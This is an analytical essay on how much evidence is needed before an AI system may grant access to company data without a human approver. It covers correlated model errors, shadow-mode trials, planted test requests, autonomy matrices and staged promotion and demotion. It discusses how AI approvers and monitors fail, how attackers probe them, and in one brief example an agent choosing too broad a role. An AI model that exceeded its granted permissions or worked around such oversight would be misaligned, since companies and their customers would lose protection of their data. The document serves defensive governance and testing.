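Francis suggests that a second system could check an AI model's decisions as it makes them. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends having a second agent compare new tasks with policy. The second check helps less the more often both systems make the same mistakes.

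If *N* models' errors have a correlation of *ρ* with each other, the group is equivalent to about *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent models. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model answering forecasting questions, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. In a simulated market, ten copies together got 67.6% of questions right, slightly fewer than the 70.2% that one copy got right alone.

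Suppose a model wrongly grants 5% of the requests it should refuse, and a second copy must also approve each request. If their errors were independent, only 0.25% of the bad requests would get past both. With a correlation of 0.68, about 3.5% would.

A second model from another company may make many of the same mistakes as the first. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Those models are now old, and predicting events is different from judging access requests. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) adds that two models' errors can appear correlated simply because both models fail on hard questions. Such failures are still a problem for a company, because the hard requests are the ones for which it wants a second opinion.

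People can miss the same things a model misses. In an Anthropic experiment, testers were about a third as likely to stop a dangerous command the classifier had missed as one it had caught.

A check is more likely to catch a mistake that the original decision missed if it uses different information. A second model that read the same chat with Meta's assistant might well have accepted the same story, but the address on file didn't depend on that story.

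### What would change Francis's mind

Francis expects AI to make low-risk access decisions on a large scale in the near future. He sets out several conditions for trusting it.

He wants systems that combine fixed rules with models and can explain their decisions. The rules would make part of each decision predictable. For the model's part, a fluent explanation should not be enough, and the company should also keep all the records needed to rerun the decision.

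His secondary checks include asking a member of the access team to confirm an unexpected decision after the system has made it. That is reasonable for a lockout, which the team member can reverse. But if the system grants a thief access to the customer database, the thief could finish copying it before anyone looks at the alert, so someone needs to confirm grants like that before they take effect.

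Francis also calls for continuous retraining and testing, including deliberate attempts to fool the model. Regular testing would help catch drift. Retraining is riskier, because a model trained on recent approvals may learn from its own mistakes unless somebody has checked those approvals.

Narrow scope is his most convincing condition, because it limits the damage even if the model is bad. He would let AI decide only in low-risk areas and keep sensitive data under human control. But somebody has to label the risk correctly. Resetting a password may look like routine customer support, but at Meta it let someone take over whole accounts. Two entitlements that are harmless separately can also break separation of duties when one person holds both.

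Francis's last condition is better governance, because he worries about liability. He and his organisation remain accountable if a model grants access wrongly, yet he sees no established standards for certifying or auditing such models. Responsibility is also harder to trace when several agents each handle part of a decision. Organisations are already accountable for their human approvers' mistakes, so the new problem is mainly how to divide the blame among the vendor, the engineers and the system's owner.

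Francis gives no numbers for any of these conditions. He doesn't say how low a model's rate of wrong grants must be, or over how many decisions it must be measured, before he would let it act alone.

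## How much evidence would justify removing the human approver?

Francis sets no numerical threshold, but a company can calculate its own from the cost of mistakes and the quality of its approvers. With plausible costs, about 150 correct grants in a row would justify removing the approver for access to harmless practice data, while access to the customer database would require about 15,000. Most companies couldn't collect that many by waiting for real requests, so they would also need to plant test requests.

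### When a human check is worth paying for

By the earlier formula, granting a request is better than refusing it when *p*, the chance that it deserves refusal, is below *D* / (*D* + *G*). Suppose a wrong grant for the customer database does $50,000 of damage on average (*G*) and a wrong denial costs $50 in lost work (*D*). These dollar figures and those that follow are illustrative. The threshold is then 50 / 50,050, or about 0.1%, so the company should grant a request only if fewer than one in 1,000 requests like it deserve refusal.

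*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) derives the same kind of threshold for deciding whether to keep a donated kidney in the standard allocation sequence or move it out. If wrongly moving a kidney is half as bad as wrongly keeping it, the system should keep it only when at least two-thirds sure that the kidney belongs there. The researchers chose seven values for this ratio in advance and reported results for all seven. A company should also try several values of *G*, because it may not know *G* to within a factor of ten. If *G* is $5,000, the threshold rises to 1%, and if *G* is $500,000, it falls to 0.01%.

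The company can also have the database owner review the request. Suppose the review takes $10 of her time and she never makes a mistake. Granting without review costs *p* × $50,000 on average, which is more than $10 when *p* is above 0.02%. Refusing without review costs (1 − *p*) × $50 on average, which is more than $10 when *p* is below 80%. Review is therefore the cheapest choice when *p* is between 0.02% and 80%. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) uses the same three-way rule for decisions about patients and also assumes that the reviewer makes no errors.

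That assumption matters a great deal, because if the owner catches a share *c* of bad requests and never refuses a good one, review costs an average of $10 + *p* × (1 − *c*) × $50,000.

| Share of bad requests the reviewer catches | Review is the cheapest choice when *p* is |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.02% to 80% |
| 99% | 0.02% to 7.3% |
| 90% | 0.022% to 0.79% |
| 50% | 0.04% to 0.16% |
| 13.6% | never |

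If a reviewer catches 90% of bad requests, the ones she misses still do enough damage that the company would do better to refuse everything once *p* passes 0.79%. If she catches only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught, review is never the best choice, because it beats granting only when *p* is above 0.147% and beats refusing only when *p* is below 0.092%.

Review can be worth its cost *R* only if *c* is greater than *R* / *D* + *R* / *G*, which here is just over 20%. The damage from a wrong grant hardly affects this minimum, but the damage from a wrong denial does. If a wrong denial cost $500 instead of $50, a reviewer who caught only 13.6% of bad requests would be worth paying for when *p* was between about 0.15% and 1.1%. So a low catch rate alone doesn't show that a company's approvers are a waste of money.

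The calculation assumes above all that the company knows *p*. In practice, the AI system has to estimate it for each request, and a model's stated confidence can be unreliable. The calculation also assumes that review causes no delay and that the reviewer is equally good at catching every kind of bad request. It considers only average losses, although a company should worry more about a loss that would bankrupt it.

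A company can have people review only some access requests. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) accounts for reviewers' own errors in its rule for sending cases to them. It shows that when reviewers can handle only a fixed number of cases, they should get the ones where review is likely to save the most. Each additional review then saves no more than the one before, so the company may lose little by dropping review for the safest half of requests.

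Removing the approver from the safest half of decisions works only if the system can identify which decisions those are, and overall accuracy doesn't show whether it can. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To meet the same 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%.

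### How many correct grants are enough?

If a system's true error rate is *ε*, the chance that it makes *n* independent decisions without an error is (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *ε* gives the highest error rate consistent with an error-free record at 95% confidence, which is about 3 / *n* for large *n*.

| Decisions without an error | The true error rate could still be as high as |
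|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A team that handles 40 requests in a quarter could see no errors from a system that gets one decision in 14 wrong. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) criticises the common practice of trusting an AI agent after ten clean approvals, because an error rate as high as 25.9% is still possible. The paper adds that this is an upper limit and that the next action is much less likely than that to fail. Someone who started with no idea of the error rate would estimate the chance that the next action fails at about one in 12.

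The number of correct grants the company needs depends on how many bad requests the approver catches. If the approver for the customer database catches every bad request, she is worth her $10 whenever *p* is above 0.02%, so the company would need about 15,000 error-free grants to justify removing her. If she catches half, it would need 7,500. If she catches only 13.6%, the 0.1% threshold for granting applies instead, and 3,000 would be enough.

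The amount of evidence needed depends even more on the damage a wrong grant could do. For practice data, a wrong grant might cost $500. Review by a perfect approver then pays only when *p* is above 2%, and 149 error-free grants would rule out a *p* that high. For the power to create administrator accounts, a wrong grant might cost $5 million, and the company would need about 1.5 million error-free grants. No company will collect that many, so counting successes can't justify removing the approver from such decisions.

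The company should count only grants as evidence. If a system correctly refuses 2,900 requests and correctly grants 100, the company still knows very little about how often the system's grants are wrong.

A single mistake doesn't have to end the trial, but it makes the trial longer. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence takes 45 tests with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two. The company has to fix the number of tests and allowed failures before it starts. If it extends the trial after every failure until the result looks good, a bad system has many more chances to pass by luck. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes a similar rule for software that reads financial documents. The company sets the confidence cut-off using one set of documents, tests it on an unused set, and never relaxes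 it after seeing the errors.

A low error rate can also add up to many errors. At 0.1%, a company that grants 10,000 requests a month would make about ten wrong grants a month. Managers may find it easier to decide how many wrong grants a year they could tolerate and work out the error rate from that. Taneja and Weber also warn about running many trials at once. If a company tests 100 kinds of decision separately and all of them have error rates at the limit, about five will pass by chance.

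Testing the system on bad requests takes far fewer cases than checking its grants. If it catches 59 bad requests without missing one, its miss rate is probably below 5%. If 1% of all requests are bad, a 5% miss rate would make about 0.05% of its grants wrong, which is below the 0.1% threshold. Showing an error rate that low from grants alone would take about 6,000 of them without an error. But the 59 test cases have to resemble real bad requests, and the 1% estimate has to be right. If 5% of requests were bad, about 0.26% of the system's grants could be wrong, and it should not be granting access at all.

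At that rate, it would take about 5,900 requests to get 59 real bad ones. Someone would also have to recognise the bad ones, which people find difficult.

### What a clean record can't show

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists three conditions for drawing conclusions from a test: the test must include enough cases, the cases must represent real use, and success must carry over to cases outside the test. Reaching 3,000 cases meets only the first condition.

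Attackers violate the second condition because they choose their requests to fool the system. A low error rate among ordinary employees is little evidence of how often a determined attacker would succeed. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that no finite test can rule out an attacker who waits to attack until the system has passed, although continued monitoring can limit the harm if the company can withdraw its approval.

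A trial also provides less evidence when many of its requests are similar. Suppose 3,000 requests arrive in 60 batches of 50, such as whole teams asking for the same folder, and errors within a batch have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula for correlated models, the 3,000 requests provide as much information as about 118 independent ones. If the trial recorded no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 2.5%, compared with 0.1% if all the requests were independent.

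Rare disasters make the average damage from a wrong grant hard to estimate. Suppose one wrong grant in 1,000 costs $40 million and the rest cost $10,000 each, so that *G* is about $50,000. A company that studied 100 wrong grants would have a 90% chance of seeing no disasters. If it saw none, it would estimate *G* at $10,000 and set its threshold at 0.5%, five times too high.

The company also needs to know which decisions were correct. The three security experts in Jing and colleagues' study disagreed on 7% of the access scenarios they labelled. A company can't demonstrate an error rate of 0.1% if the experts judging the decisions disagree on 7% of them. It can measure errors precisely only for requests where the facts determine the right answer, and it should probably leave disputed requests to a person.

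Finally, the record describes only the system that produced it. If the vendor replaces the model, or the company changes its instructions or the data it reads, the old results may no longer apply. At 40 requests a quarter, a company would need nearly 19 years to reach 3,000, and no AI model stays in use that long. The company can save some work by rerunning old requests through the new version and investigating those where the decision changes. But if anyone has used the old requests to tune the new version, it may do better on them than on new ones.

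### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the AI system decides live requests, but its decisions have no effect. The database owner still makes the real decisions, and the company compares the two. This shows how the system handles the company's own messy requests without putting any data at risk.

The owner should not see the AI's answer before she decides. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) uses "shadow mode" more loosely, to mean that an agent proposes and a person decides. That arrangement is useful, but it is a poor way to compare the agent with the person, because the proposal influences the person's decision. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that people become less independent of a machine as they work with it, and recommends having them form a judgement before seeing its answer.

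Taneja and Weber point out that if the record from supervised use counts only actions that a person approved, a clean record may show only that the approver was good at rejecting bad ones. The company needs to know how often the AI would fail without the approver.

Agreement between the AI and the owner doesn't prove that both are right. Suppose they decide the same 10,000 requests in shadow mode. Both approve 9,300, both refuse 100, and they disagree on 600. Investigating only the disagreements would miss any requests that both wrongly approved. If the company investigated a random 600 of the 9,300 joint approvals and found nothing wrong, about 45 of the 9,300 (0.5%) could still be bad.

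Getting down to 0.1% would take nearly 3,000 investigations. Each might involve calling the requester's manager and checking later how they used the data. At $50 apiece, the total would be almost $150,000, or about as much as three wrong grants. That is a reasonable price for a large company with thousands of requests a month, but a small one would be better off keeping the approver.

The investigators should not know what the AI or the owner decided. They should also be independent of the vendor and the team that wants to use the system. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, doesn't let an organisation rely on its own measurements of human oversight when the consequences of failure are serious. The same rule makes sense for measurements of the AI.

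Shadow mode may overstate how well the system will handle attacks, because attackers have no reason to probe a system whose decisions have no effect, and employees can't learn which excuses it accepts. It may also understate how well the system would do if it could ask questions, because the owner can question the requester before deciding, while the AI normally has to work with whatever the request contained.

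### Comparing the AI with the approver

Non-inferiority is a fairer standard than perfection for deciding whether the AI system can replace the owner. The system meets it if it performs at least as well as she does, or worse by no more than a margin that the company fixes in advance.

Researchers have developed tests for whether a language model can justifiably replace annotators, the people who label data. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares a model with each of several annotators, allowing for the model's lower cost. Under its criterion, replacement is justified if the model beats at least half of them. *AltRA-Test* (2026) tests whether replacing people with the model would reduce the overall agreement among annotations.

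These tests are less suitable for access decisions, where reviewers may agree only because they approve nearly everything. The company should instead give the AI and the owner the same requests and compare their decisions with answers that somebody else has established.

Only requests that either the AI or the human approver gets right, but not both, help show which is better. In Anthropic's experiment there were 806 such requests, and the classifier was right on 800 of them, so it clearly did better at that task. Even a small trial can show a gap that large, because if the two were equally good, the AI would be right on five out of five such requests only about 3% of the time.

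Smaller gaps are much harder to establish. Suppose the company uses 40 bad requests, and the owner catches 30 (75%) while the AI catches 36 (90%). If they both catch the same 28, the AI alone catches eight and the owner alone catches two. If the two were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the AI would still occur about 5.5% of the time, so the evidence would fall slightly short of the usual 5% threshold.

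The company has to compare wrong denials as well, with a separate margin for each type of error because their costs are so different.

The company should also test how well the owner decides when she can see the AI's advice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who fail to notice how much of the AI's information they already have. When a person still knows a fair amount that the AI doesn't, the two together can do better than either alone, so an AI that only matches the person isn't good enough to replace her. When the person and the AI know mostly the same things, the AI should take over as soon as it performs better than she does. The owner of a customer database may know that the refunds team already has a copy of the data with the names removed. If that information isn't in any system the AI can read, the company should probably keep asking her.

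### Planted requests and deliberate attacks

A planted request is a bad request that the company makes to test whether the approver catches it. The company doesn't have to wait for 5,900 requests, and it knows the right answer because it wrote the request. The enforcement point has to block the access even if someone approves the request.

*R-BED* gives credit for human oversight only if evaluators have measured it with planted errors at a realistic workload. They should record how many errors the reviewer catches and how often she intervenes wrongly, and check that she has the authority to stop the action. The same 59 planted requests could test the AI and the owner together, and would give the company the catch rate it needs for the cost formula.

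If the company sends the owner 59 bad requests in one week, she will soon become suspicious and catch far more of them than she normally would. Spreading the requests over several months measures her usual performance more accurately, but it delays the decision about the AI.

A set of 59 bad requests tests only the kinds that somebody thought to include. A system that easily catches requests for too much access may still miss requests from stolen accounts. The company needs five sets, or 295 requests, to show that the miss rate is below 5% for each of stolen accounts, false excuses, excessive access, broken separation of duties and planted instructions.

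Well-designed attack tests can provide a lot of evidence quickly. Kaur gives the example of an attack that works against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. Surviving it once is as strong a sign of safety as passing about 4,400 ordinary tests, if an unsafe system fails one ordinary test in 1,000 and a safe one fails one in 2,000. An attack that works equally well against safe and unsafe systems provides no evidence, however often it succeeds. The company should therefore try its attacks first on systems it already knows to be safe or unsafe.

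*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) finds that language models' failures follow patterns instead of being spread evenly, and that measuring very rare failures by random sampling takes an impractical number of tests. These findings give testers another reason to look for weak spots. When they find one failure, they should try variations of it. They should also keep some attacks secret from the people improving the system, as Apollo Research did with Anthropic.

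### Monitoring after release

The company still needs to check a sample of the AI's grants after they take effect. Suppose the AI makes 10,000 grants a month and the company investigates a random 5% of them, or 500. If a change in the model raised the rate of wrong grants from 0.1% to 1%, the company would have a 99% chance of finding at least one in the first month. It would have a 39% chance even at the old rate, so one wrong grant is weak evidence that something has changed. Finding five in a month would be a good reason to bring the approver back.

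Monitoring finds this problem only after about 100 wrong access grants have taken effect. That may be acceptable for practice data but not for a customer database, where monitoring can't make up for weak evidence before release.

Planted requests are useful here too, because the company can use them to detect a rise in the miss rate without waiting for real bad requests. It should also keep investigating some of the AI's refusals.

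### Prescription renewals in Utah

Medicine already has a staged trial in which an AI system takes over approvals. Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some existing prescriptions through Doctronic, an AI service. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) sets out three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
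2. For the next 1,000, physicians review each renewal afterwards.
3. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The agreement doesn't set pass marks for these phases, but a later one with another company, Legion, does. That agreement covers psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, it requires physicians to agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

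This is not much evidence by the standards for the customer database. The AI could disagree with physicians four times in the first 250 and still pass, and its true disagreement rate could then be as high as 3.6%. After nine disagreements in the next 1,000, the rate could be as high as 1.6%. But many disagreements are harmless, and the state has limited the damage in other ways. Neither system may prescribe controlled substances or start a new treatment, and pharmacists can send any of Doctronic's renewals to a physician. Renewing a prescription is also more like keeping an entitlement in an access review than granting a new one.

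The results depend on who judges the AI's recommendations. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician didn't approve a renewal, a second reviewed it with more information. At least one of the two agreed with the AI 97% of the time.

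This procedure could only raise the AI's score, though the second physician may well have been right. The second physician did not review renewals that the first had approved, so any mistakes among them went undetected. A fairer test would have included a random sample of those renewals in the second review. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review.

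Even a statewide program can take a long time to collect a few thousand cases. In Utah's trial of AI prescription refills, Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, according to figures in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). About three months after the trial began, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page said that the trial was still in its first phase and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when they deliberately attacked the system. When the state's medical board urged that the program be suspended, the Utah Department of Commerce replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill (*Medical Board Doctronic Response*, 2026).

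### Standards from drug trials and engineering

Kaur recounts that early drug approvals treated a lack of observed harm in small trials as evidence of safety. After thalidomide and other failures, regulators required researchers to run trials large enough to detect the harm in question and to register their plans in advance. A company could easily do the same by writing down its costs, error limits and number of tests before shadow mode begins, and giving the document to an auditor.

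Engineers also define reliability more narrowly than AI developers usually define accuracy. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes reliability as performing an intended function dependably over a stated period and under stated conditions. "The system is 99.9% accurate" states neither a period nor conditions. A better claim would be that over the next six months, fewer than one in 1,000 of the system's grants of 14-day, read-only access to support staff will be wrong. If a contractor asks for a year of access, the company can see that its evidence doesn't cover the request.

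Product tests are only part of the evidence needed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) notes that aviation, nuclear power and medical devices always require evidence about how an organisation builds and runs its systems, as well as product tests. *R-BED* says evaluators should assume two safeguards may fail together until they have tested them with both impaired. For an AI approver, that could mean sending it planted requests while the personnel feed is out of date and the monitoring system is down.

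*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise AI agents as they work, because testing before release can't cover everything an agent might do. This is a strong objection to removing the human when an agent can choose among thousands of actions. An AI approver that can only grant or refuse one kind of access is much easier to test, although the requests it reads can still contain anything. The human supervisor also has to pass the same tests as the AI. If the owner misses most of the planted requests, keeping her in place doesn't solve the problem, and the company should refuse more requests or limit what any single approval can unlock.

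## How can autonomy be widened in stages?

A company that can't collect 15,000 error-free grants can still let an AI system decide some requests for the customer database. If the company limits what each grant allows, a mistake does less damage, so the company needs less evidence before letting the system act alone. It can widen the limits as evidence comes in and tighten them after a failure.

Several published scales describe stages of autonomy. Most are proposals, and they describe what each level means in more detail than how a system should move from one to the next.

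### From cockpits and cars to security teams

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a way to decide which functions of a system to automate, and how far. It divides them into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each of which can be automated to a different degree. For the support employee's request, software could look up her training record by itself, the database's owner could decide whether to approve access, and software could then create the entitlement if the owner approved.

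The best-known scale is SAE J3016, the car industry's standard for driving automation, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car controls steering and speed, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. Security specialists have borrowed these levels because regulators, manufacturers and insurers all use them.

An AI system's autonomy level in a company should depend on what the organisation has chosen to allow, whereas a car's level mostly describes what the manufacturer built. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) draws this distinction for AI agents and expects most real uses to stay in the lower three of its five levels, where people still start or supervise the work. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also separates permission to take part in an action from freedom to do it alone. For example, an AI system might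 be technically able to create entitlements but allowed to do so only after the owner approves, and buying a better model would not change what it may do with or without approval.

### Two scales for security work

Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, adapted the driving levels for SOCs. Reavis (2026), in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, proposed a six-level scale for AI agents in general. Reavis heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and presented the scale as an invitation to discuss the idea. The two sets of numbers don't match:

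| Level | Five-level SOC scale | Six-level agent scale |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0 | – |
| Advisory | 1 | 0 |
| Supervised | 2 | 1 for single actions, 2 for whole plans |
| Conditional | 3 | 3 |
| Independent | 4 | 4 |
| Sets its own goals | – | 5 |

A vendor that advertises "Level 1" could therefore be selling a system that only gives advice or one that carries out approved actions.

Mohsin and colleagues tie autonomy to trust with a formula:

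*A* = 1 − (*λ*₁*C* + *λ*₂*R*)(1 − *T*)

*A* is autonomy, *C* the complexity of the task, *R* its risk and *T* the analysts' trust in the AI, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The *λ*s are weights. Human involvement is whatever remains, 1 − *A*. Trust comes from a second formula:

*T* = *α*₁*E* + *α*₂*P* + *α*₃(1 − *U*)

Here *E* is how well the system explains itself, *P* its past performance and *U* its uncertainty, and the three weights add up to 1.

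The formulas produce some alarming results. Suppose the customer database has a complexity of 0.5 and a risk of 0.9, and both *λ*s are 0.5. With trust at 0.5, autonomy is 0.65, which falls between the ranges for supervised (0.4–0.6) and conditional (0.7–0.8) autonomy. With trust at 0.9, autonomy is 0.93, which is at the independent level. At full trust, risk no longer affects the result, so a fully trusted system could grant administrator rights on its own. Trust can also be high when performance is poor. With equal weights, a system that explains itself perfectly and is never uncertain gets a trust score of two-thirds even if its performance score is zero, and that would be enough for conditional autonomy over the customer database.

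Mohsin and colleagues give no values for the weights and did not test the formulas against outcomes. They also describe the trust required for particular tasks only in words, such as "high" for blocking a known malicious address and "medium" for sorting phishing emails with human review. They tried an AI assistant in a simulated attack on a port, mostly at the supervised level. False alarms fell from 70% to 35%, and the average response time fell from eight hours to 90 minutes. Analysts checked everything at first and later stepped in only when they saw a need. The researchers describe this as earned trust, but analysts who had stopped paying attention would have behaved much the same way.

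Reavis suggests that who authorises a system should depend on how autonomous it is. A business owner could authorise a system that needs approval for every action, a formal review board would authorise conditional autonomy, and independent autonomy would need an executive to accept the risk in writing. Reviews might be yearly for the least autonomous systems and weekly near the top of the scale. He thinks no company should use Level 5 today.

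His second level, where a person approves a whole plan, may suit access decisions well. Instead of answering four requests, the owner could approve one plan for the refund investigation, giving four named employees access to one table for a week. Claude Code users object to plans far more often than to single prompts. But a careless approval of a plan like this would open access for four people at once.

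### The autonomy matrix

A single level for a whole AI system hides differences between its actions. The same system might look up staff records, create entitlements and email suppliers. An autonomy matrix, a template for security teams from 2026, has one row for each workflow and sets a separate level for each of five classes of action:

| Class | Example in access management | What a mistake does |
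|---|---|---|
| Read | Looking up a requester's training | Changes nothing, but may expose data |
| Write | Suspending an account | The system can reverse it |
| Send | Emailing a supplier | Nobody can take the message back |
| Spend | Buying a software licence | The money may be gone before anyone looks |
| Delete | Erasing an account and its files | Only a saved copy can bring them back |

An action counts as a write only if the AI can undo every change itself, in the same system and without a backup. If an action falls into two classes, the lower of their levels applies.

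Besides the levels, each row names an accountable person, a gate, the residual risk and the events that would reopen the decision. The gate is the point at which a person approves, overrides or reverses an action. For requests to the customer database, a row might look like this:

- Autonomy: independent for reading staff records, conditional for creating entitlements, supervised for emails to anyone outside the access team
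- Accountable person: the head of customer data
- Gate: the database's owner approves anything outside the limits and can withdraw any grant
- Residual risk: a thief with a stolen account could read some customer records, so the database caps how many each person can open in a day
- Reevaluation: after any wrong grant, any missed test request or a change of model, and in any case after six months

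When a row reaches its expiry date, every class above the supervised level drops to supervised. The AI then cannot act alone in those classes until the accountable person renews the row, based on the AI's recent record.

Five metrics show whether a company is keeping the matrix properly:

- rows that have expired without a renewal
- the time between a trigger event and a change in the system's actual settings
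- renewals with no evidence behind them
- mismatches between the recorded levels and the permissions the AI really has
- incidents caused by actions that a row allowed

These are sensible measures of record-keeping, but a company could do well on all five while its AI granted 5% of bad requests. Few wrong grants become known incidents, so the company still needs audits and planted requests.

### Can a company take back a grant?

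The matrix classifies granting a permission as a write because the system that adds the permission can also remove it. Anything done with the permission in the meantime is listed under residual risk. This puts granting access to the customer database in the same class as isolating a laptop, although reconnecting the laptop ends most of the harm, while removing database access doesn't recover records that were already copied. A script that copies 2,000 records a second could take a million in just over eight minutes.

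The matrix's rule for when to require human approval works better here. A person should approve an action in advance if the company can't undo it faster than the damage spreads. Under this rule, the AI can clearly grant access to practice data on its own, but a person should approve access to the full customer table unless somebody is ready to react within minutes.

The classification is easy to fix because the matrix already classifies scripts by what they do, and a company can classify access grants by what they let the holder do. Read access to customer records then resembles a send, because the data may leave for good. Administrator rights cover all five classes, so they get the lowest level of autonomy the company has set for any of them.

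A daily limit also makes a grant of access safer. If the database lets each person open only 500 records a day, a thief with one account would need more than five years to copy a million.

### The support employee's request at each stage

Suppose support staff receive 200 grants of access to the customer database each month. The company could take these requests through the following stages:

| Stage | What happens to her request | What the AI needs to enter the stage |
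|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The AI decides, with no effect, and the owner decides as usual | Permission from the accountable person |
| Advisory | The owner writes down her answer, then sees the AI's | It catches at least as many planted bad requests as she does |
| Supervised | She approves, and the AI creates the entitlement | 59 recommendations in a row with the right role and end date |
| Conditional | The AI alone grants a narrow view of the data | It catches 295 planted bad requests, 59 of each of five kinds |
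| Independent | The AI alone grants 14 days of access to the whole table | It catches 745, or 149 of each kind |

The supervised stage mainly tests whether the AI carries out decisions properly or chooses too broad a role, as the agent did in Anthropic's billing example. It is also the time to practise withdrawing access and to measure how long an existing connection stays open afterwards.

At the conditional stage, the employee gets only records of failed refunds, without card numbers, up to 500 a day for two days. The AI can make no more than five such grants an hour and 15 a day, and only to support staff with current training. The owner decides everything else. Normal work requires a little over one grant per working hour, so the hourly cap leaves plenty of room. The daily cap matters more if the AI fails completely. If these limits reduce the average damage from a wrong grant to $5,000,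 the daily cap would limit the damage to $75,000 a day, while the hourly cap alone would allow $200,000 over eight hours.

The limits also reduce the evidence the AI needs. If a perfect reviewer costs $10 a request, review is no longer worthwhile once fewer than 0.2% of these narrower grants are wrong. If the AI catches all 59 planted requests of each kind, its miss rate is unlikely to be above 5%, which is good enough if no more than 4% of requests are bad. For access to the whole table, where a wrong grant costs $50,000, the threshold falls to 0.02%. If 1% of requests are bad, the AI can then miss no more than 2% of them, so the last stage needs 149 planted requests of each kind.

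A determined company could run 745 tests, but the result depends on the assumptions that only 1% of requests are bad and that the planted ones resemble what a real thief would write. If either is wrong, the caps limit the loss at the conditional stage, but at the independent stage a thief could take the company's whole customer list. The customer database should therefore probably stay at the conditional stage, while practice data moves on to the independent stage.

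Automation may save less than expected. Dropping the owner's review of 200 requests saves $2,000 a month, but investigating 20 of the AI's grants at $50 each costs half of that. At this volume, faster refunds for customers are a better reason to automate than lower costs.

### Promotion and demotion

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, give unusually exact rules for moving an AI agent between levels of autonomy, one skill at a time. Promotion requires the share of outputs that a person had to correct to be below a fixed ceiling and lower than it was three periods earlier, and a person must authorise the change. Demotion is automatic. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a network operations agent that is similarly promoted partly on how often people override it, and demoted in any single category of incident where failures pass a limit.

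Correction rates are risky evidence for access decisions, because they also fall when the owner stops reading. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this and recommend occasionally planting errors. Oddly, their rule also prevents a system with no corrections from being promoted, because its rate can't fall any further. Once the AI acts alone, hardly anyone is left to correct it, so a low rate is even weaker evidence.

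Planted requests can be used to test the AI at every level of autonomy. The company could send it ten a month and return it to the supervised level after a single miss. A system with a true miss rate of 2% would fail this test by chance in about 18% of months, which is acceptable because a month of unnecessary review costs only $2,000. The company should be slower to promote the AI than to demote it, because a mistaken promotion costs far more than a mistaken demotion.

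Other events should trigger a demotion before any error appears. One is a switch to a new model. *Soei* (2026), a framework for coding agents, similarly withdraws autonomy when repeated tests show that an upgrade has made results worse. The AI should also stop granting access on its own when the personnel records it relies on are out of date, or when it reaches its daily cap.

Reavis suggests that an AI might drop to a lower level of autonomy automatically during a security incident. That makes sense for granting access, but it would be a serious mistake for containment, because the software would need approval before acting when speed matters most.

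Returning access decisions to people is safe only if they can handle the volume. A company that makes 10,000 grants a month would send its approvers nearly 500 requests each working day. Anthropic's testers missed nearly every dangerous command after 50 prompts. An attacker might set off the alarm on purpose so that an exhausted approver reviews their request. For busy workflows, the company should queue or refuse the excess requests and send approvers only as many as they can read.

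Demotion also doesn't revoke access that the AI has already granted. With 200 grants a month, about 93 are active at any time if each lasts 14 days, and about 13 if each lasts two. After a failure, the owner would have to suspend the active grants, close any open connections and check the logs to see who read what, which is a strong argument for keeping grants short.

### Dormant access and administrator rights

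Removing unused access needs far less evidence. If a wrong removal costs $50 and a review costs $10, automatic removal is cheaper as long as fewer than one in five removals are wrong. Fourteen correct removals in a row would rule out a rate that high.

Removing unused access still requires precautions. The AI should suspend an entitlement first and delete it only after more than three months, so that a quarterly job that needs it has time to fail and someone has time to report the failure. Emergency accounts need an exemption because they are supposed to sit unused. A daily cap on suspensions would prevent the AI from locking out a whole department because of a faulty activity log. Restoring access has to count as a new grant, since the person asking for it may be an attacker who has taken over a forgotten account.

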